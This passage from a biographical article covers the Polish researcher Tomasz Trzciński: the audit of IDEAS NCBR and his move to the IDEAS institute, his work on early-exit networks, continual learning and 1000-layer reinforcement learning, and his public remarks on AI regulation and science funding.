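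A better argument against the company was that by the end of 2024 it had produced about 130 scientific papers but no commercial product or licence, although its founding document required it to develop and commercialise research as well as publish. NIK directed much of this criticism at NCBR, which in 2023 had approved a plan to spend 428 million zloty on the company by 2028 and expected to recover only 0.7% of that from commercialisation. NCBR's director answered that basic research takes 20 to 25 years to reach the market. NIK pointed out that under the original 2020 plan only a fifth of the company's groups were to do basic research.

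None of these accounts records anything Trzciński said or did in the dispute. NIK doesn't name the six leaders who backed the warning. He didn't sign the *Polityka* letter, but its signatories wrote as recipients of the magazine's awards and scholarships, so his not signing is weak evidence of his opinion.

### The IDEAS Research Institute

The government decided to resolve the problem by giving Sankowski a new institute. The digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, and the science minister, Dariusz Wieczorek, announced it on 3 October 2024, two days after Borowik took office. Poland's chamber of information technology and telecommunications, PIIT (2024), welcomed the solution the next day but regretted that the problem had arisen. Wieczorek wanted the institute to be fully operational by 1 January 2025. On 25 February, the cabinet adopted the regulation to create the institute and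 placed it under the ministers of digital affairs and defence. Sankowski is its director.

NIK found that all of IDEAS NCBR's research leaders resigned between 2 October 2024 and 28 February 2025. The company had 120 researchers at the end of 2023, but by the end of March 2025 it had 90 employees, 54 of them in research. NIK held NCBR responsible for failing to keep the leaders or arrange an orderly replacement. According to a notice from IDEAS NCBR, it became part of AKCES NCBR, another NCBR company that supports start-ups, on 12 December 2025.

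The date of Trzciński's own move is uncertain. IDEAS NCBR still counted him among its leaders in August 2024, but in a December 2024 notice it mentioned only his university post and the ELLIS unit. NIK gives no names or individual dates for the resignations. He can't have joined the institute before it was created in February 2025, and he was there by 2026, when Sektor 3.0 introduced him as the institute's director of research and development.

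That title appears both in a speaker biography and in Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026), a news agency report of 18 November that quotes him from the institute's own press release. The same report names him as director of ELLIS Unit Warsaw, which now operates at the institute. Warsaw University of Technology and the University of Warsaw have co-hosted the unit since December 2025, so two of his employers now share responsibility for it.

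The press release was about the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI), a planned virtual institute with 33 partner institutions. The IDEAS Research Institute is the only partner in Poland. The European Commission has set aside €17 million for ELAI over five years, and work is due to begin on 1 January 2027. Trzciński said that membership would give the institute and the ELLIS unit access to shared European research funding.

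## What has he worked on since BinBoost, and what has he said about AI?

After BinBoost, Trzciński kept looking for ways to reduce computation, but mostly in neural networks instead of image descriptors. His group calls this work zero-waste machine learning. His list of publications at Warsaw University of Technology also includes papers on 3D shapes, the popularity of online videos and preventing the theft of trained models. His most prominent recent paper, on reinforcement learning, uses much deeper networks that take more compute to train. In public, he has spoken about regulation, hype, jobs and science funding.

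### Zero-waste machine learning

In *Zero-Waste Machine Learning*, Trzcinski, Twardowski and colleagues (2024) proposed reducing the computation a network needs by reusing earlier calculations, partial information available while it runs, and knowledge from previous training. Engineers usually shrink the network or approximate its calculations instead. As an example of partial information, IDEAS NCBR says that knowing photographs come from a beach reduces the computation needed to identify the objects in them.

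Zero Time Waste is the group's main method for reusing calculations. Wołczyk, Wójcik and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS in 2021 in a paper of the same name, with Trzciński as the last of seven authors. A longer version appeared in the journal *Neural Networks* in 2023.

The method improves on the early-exit network, which has small classifiers, called exits, attached to several of its layers. Each exit estimates the probability of every class. If the highest probability is above a chosen threshold, the network outputs that class and stops computing. Otherwise the picture continues to the next exit, and a conventional early-exit network discards the earlier exit's prediction.

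Discarded answers can be useful because an earlier exit sometimes classifies a picture correctly when a later one doesn't. Wołczyk and colleagues estimated that perfect use of the earlier answers would remove about 57% of the errors that one network, ResNet-56, made on a collection of small photographs. No real method can achieve this, since it would require always knowing which exit is right.

Zero Time Waste reuses the answers in two ways. First, each exit receives the scores of the previous exit along with the features from its own layer, so it can correct an answer instead of starting again. Second, the method combines the probabilities from all the exits so far. At exit m, the combined probability of class i is

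q(i) = b(i) · p₁(i)^w₁ · p₂(i)^w₂ · … · p_m(i)^w_m / Z

where p₁(i) is the probability that the first exit gives to class i, and the exponent w₁ sets how much that exit counts. The factor b(i) adjusts for the class, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training sets the exponents and class factors separately for each exit and leaves the original network unchanged, so engineers can add exits to a network that they have already trained.

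For an invented example, take a network with three exits and a threshold of 0.9 that must decide whether a photograph shows a bird or an aeroplane. The exits give "bird" a probability of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.80. None of these reaches 0.9, so a conventional early-exit network would continue to its last layer. Zero Time Waste, with all exponents and class factors set to 1 for simplicity, proceeds as follows:

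- **Exit 1:** "bird" has 0.60, so the computation continues.
- **Exit 2:** the products are 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 for "bird" and 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10 for "aeroplane". The combined probability of "bird" is 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82, which is still too low.
- **Exit 3:** the products are 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36 and 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. "Bird" now has 0.36 / 0.38 = 0.95, and the computation stops.

Plain multiplication treats the exits as independent, but their answers are correlated because they share a network, which is one reason for learning the exponents. Multiplication also keeps a class's combined probability low if any one exit gives it a very low probability, so a single confident mistake is less likely to end the computation than with an ordinary average.

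The table shows accuracy in two of the 2021 tests. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small images in 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger and harder collection. "Independent exits" refers to Shallow-Deep Networks, an earlier method that discards unused answers.

| Computation, as a share of the full network | CIFAR-100, Zero Time Waste | CIFAR-100, independent exits | ImageNet, Zero Time Waste | ImageNet, independent exits |
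|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 51.3% | 47.1% | 34.9% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 62.1% | 57.2% | 54.9% | 53.8% |
| 75% | 68.4% | 64.7% | 70.6% | 69.7% |
| 100% | 70.7% | 69.0% | 76.3% | 75.8% |

Zero Time Waste matched the original CIFAR-100 network's accuracy of 68.4% with a quarter less computation. On ImageNet, its advantage over independent exits was only about one percentage point. Both methods lost a lot of accuracy at the smallest computing budget.

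Wołczyk and colleagues also applied the method to networks that play Atari video games. It saved around 45% of the computation in Q*bert without lowering the score, and 60% in Pong with a small drop. They measured the savings in arithmetic operations, not electricity, although IDEAS NCBR calls the group's models "green".

The method still made some confident mistakes at its early exits, such as classifying some birds as aeroplanes. These exits responded to blue sky, sharp edges and grey silhouettes, and stopped the computation before later layers could detect finer features.

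Trzciński also wants to use such networks in particle physics. According to the description of his current grant from the National Science Centre (NCN), he plans to integrate efficient networks that adapt to their input into the computing infrastructure of an experiment at CERN, where collisions produce huge amounts of data.

### Continual learning

The group's other main line of work, continual learning, is about training one model on a series of tasks. If a network learns to recognise birds and then trains only on flowers, the new training changes the weights it used for birds, and its accuracy on birds can collapse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Retraining on everything avoids the problem, but it repeats old computation and requires keeping all the old pictures. Trzciński's publications include several alternatives, such as limiting how far each weight can move (2022),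 dividing the tasks among several expert networks (2024), and training one model on the tasks in turn and then merging the versions from each stage (2024). Another 2024 paper deals with learning new classes without any stored examples of the old ones.

His list of selected papers ends in 2024, so it doesn't cover the group's latest work. Bortkiewicz, one of his doctoral students, lists four conference papers from 2025 in *Michał Bortkiewicz*, including one on continual learning. Trzciński co-authored only one of the four, but it won a best paper award.

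### Reinforcement learning without rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions and learns from the results, usually by receiving a reward when it does well. In a long maze, it may get a single reward after hundreds of steps, which is very little information for adjusting millions of weights. Networks for controlling simulated robots therefore usually had only two to five layers, while large language and image models had hundreds. Earlier researchers got better results from wider layers, but found that adding more layers helped little or even did harm. In Science in Poland's *Leap in AI development. Polish researchers break impasse in reinforcement learning*, Trzciński recalled a consensus that such models had to be shallow "and nothing could be done about it".

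In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained networks with up to 1,024 layers. They used contrastive reinforcement learning, an existing method that needs no rewards or human demonstrations. The agent moves around and records where it goes. If it took action a in state s and later reached state g, the method treats g as a goal that the action led towards, and treats states from other recordings as goals that it did not.

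Two networks, together called the critic, turn the state and action into one list of 64 numbers, φ(s, a), and the goal into another, ψ(g). The score is higher when the two lists are closer together:

f(s, a, g) = −‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖

(The formula in the paper leaves out the minus sign, but the training needs it.) Training minimises

loss = −log( exp f(s, a, g⁺) / Σⱼ exp f(s, a, gⱼ) )

where g⁺ is the state that the agent really reached and the sum runs over g⁺ and the wrong answers. For example, if the distance is 1 to the right state and 3 and 4 to two wrong ones, the exponentials are 0.368, 0.050 and 0.018. The right state has 0.368 / 0.436 = 84% of the total, and the loss is 0.17. If all three distances were equal, its share would be a third and the loss 1.10. Training therefore moves matching pairs together and other pairs apart, much as BinBoost's training did with image patches.

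A third network, the actor, learns to choose the actions that the critic scores highly for the agent's goal.

### What made the depth trainable

Wang and colleagues combined three existing techniques:

- **Residual connections** add the input of a block of four layers to its output, so that h becomes h + F(h). Each block only has to learn a change to h, and the training signal has a direct path back to the early layers.
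- **Layer normalisation** rescales the numbers within each layer, which keeps them from growing or shrinking out of control over hundreds of layers.
- **Swish activation** applies the smooth function x / (1 + e⁻ˣ) to each number. The more common ReLU function turns every negative number into zero.

Results were clearly worse without layer normalisation, or with ReLU in place of Swish. The project also needed a lot of data, which came from 512 parallel simulations run for 100 to 400 million steps.

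The training objective also mattered. Standard methods such as SAC (soft actor-critic), which estimate future rewards, either did not improve or got worse with more than four layers.

Widening the layers also helped, but on the three tasks in this comparison, going from 256 units per layer to as many as 2,048 helped less than doubling the depth from four layers to eight. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights, while doubling the depth only doubles it.

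### Results in simulation

The team tested a robot arm, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, all in simulation. The score is the average number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 | 2.5× |
| Arm Push Hard | 171 | 410 | 2.4× |
| Arm Binpick Hard | 38 | 219 | 5.7× |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8× |
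| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3× |
| Ant U4-Maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25× |
| Ant U5-Maze | 0.97 | 61 | 63× |
| Humanoid | 12.6 | 649 | 52× |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50× |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051× |

Wang and colleagues report gains of 2- to 50-fold. The largest multiples are the least informative, because the starting scores were close to zero. In Humanoid Big Maze, even the 64-layer agent was near its goal only about 6% of the time. The rise from 12.6 to 649 on the plain Humanoid task is more impressive, since the agent went from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

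Scores often jumped at a certain depth instead of rising gradually, and the humanoid's behaviour changed with depth too. With four layers, it fell or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, the humanoid with 64 layers struggled at the wall and collapsed. With 256 layers, it sometimes folded forward and levered itself over the wall, or sat on top and wriggled across.

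The critic's scores help explain the improvement. In one maze, the ant had to walk away from the goal at first to get around a wall. The four-layer critic gave high scores to positions that were close to the goal in a straight line, even with the wall in between, while the 64-layer critic gave high scores along the actual route.

Deep networks could also have done better simply because they explored more and collected better data. To test this, the team had one network collect all the data while a deep and a shallow network learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both learners did badly when the collector was shallow. Depth therefore helped networks both collect useful data and learn from it.

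### Costs and limits

Wang and colleagues say their method's main limitation is the computation it requires. In the humanoid's U-shaped maze, training took 3.2 hours with four layers and 134 hours with 1,024. In the longer run, only the critic had 1,024 layers. The team kept the actor at 512 because its training became unstable at the start with 1,024.

The 64-layer networks passed SAC's final score in less training time on seven of the ten tasks. In the two humanoid mazes, they eventually came close but never passed it. Extra depth mostly failed when the agent had to learn from a fixed set of recordings instead of collecting its own, and performance fell sharply in two of three environments.

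Science in Poland reported that the deeper models use no more energy "per output". This can't be true per action, because 64 layers take roughly 16 times as much calculation as four of the same width, but it may be true per success on some tasks. The humanoid spent 52 times as long near its goal, which more than makes up for the extra calculation, while the arm in the easier pushing task improved only 2.5-fold.

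One possible remedy is to train a small network to imitate the deep one. The team discussed this in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *[NeurIPS Best Paper] 1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*.

### Credit and the award

Benjamin Eysenbach of Princeton led the work, according to Science in Poland. Latent Space traces it to undergraduate research seminars there. Kevin Wang of Princeton is listed first among the paper's five authors, and Trzciński is listed fourth. Trzciński gave much of the credit to Michał Bortkiewicz, whom he supervises with Piotr Miłoś. In Warsaw University of Technology's *NeurIPS 2025 Best Paper Awards in the Hands of Our Researchers* (2025), he said the partnership with Princeton "would not have been possible without Michał's phenomenal contribution". He also said the paper relied on JaxGCRL, a set of fast simulations that Bortkiewicz had developed with Eysenbach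 and others. None of these accounts describes Trzciński's own part in the research.

NeurIPS (2025) gave awards to seven papers: four best papers, including the 1,000-layer paper and one from the datasets and benchmarks track, and three runners-up. Press counts differ, and Science in Poland mentions five winners. The committee praised the 1,000-layer paper for challenging the assumption that reinforcement learning provides too little information to train large networks.

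### Public remarks on AI and science funding

On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Trzciński told IDEAS NCBR that day that the direction was right but could slow European development. He compared AI to a high-speed train that regulation makes less likely to derail but slower than its competitors. He hoped the planned European agency would advise governments rather than become an "AI police", which he thought unworkable because models and data are too widely spread. He also doubted that rules for commercial AI would leave research unaffected, since people and knowledge move between the two.

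He wanted clear legal limits on the use of personal data, especially in medicine and in profiling people. But he expected systems whose workings people can understand to do more for public trust than regulation alone.

In January 2024, at an event on European research funding, Trzciński named three threats from AI, as IDEAS NCBR (2024) reported. The first was hype that exceeds what the technology can do, disappoints the public and leaves research short of money. The second was that people could lose the habit of thinking, just as some Google Maps users can no longer read a map. The third was that people could take too seriously claims that AI will eliminate half of today's jobs. He called these claims media disinformation and worried that they would put people off becoming lawyers or teachers.

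None of these remarks deals with extreme risks from AI or with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, so they don't show his views on either subject.

In December 2025, after the NeurIPS award, he told Science in Poland that Polish funding for science and basic research was "insufficient" and not comparable to funding in other developed countries. The prize-winning paper had support from Poland's National Science Centre and his university, but also from Princeton's AI laboratory.

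In the same interview, he said he hoped the new methods would help develop models that improve themselves and generate new scientific ideas. He also mentioned new medical treatments as a possible result. The paper tested the method only on simulated robots, so these uses remain speculative.
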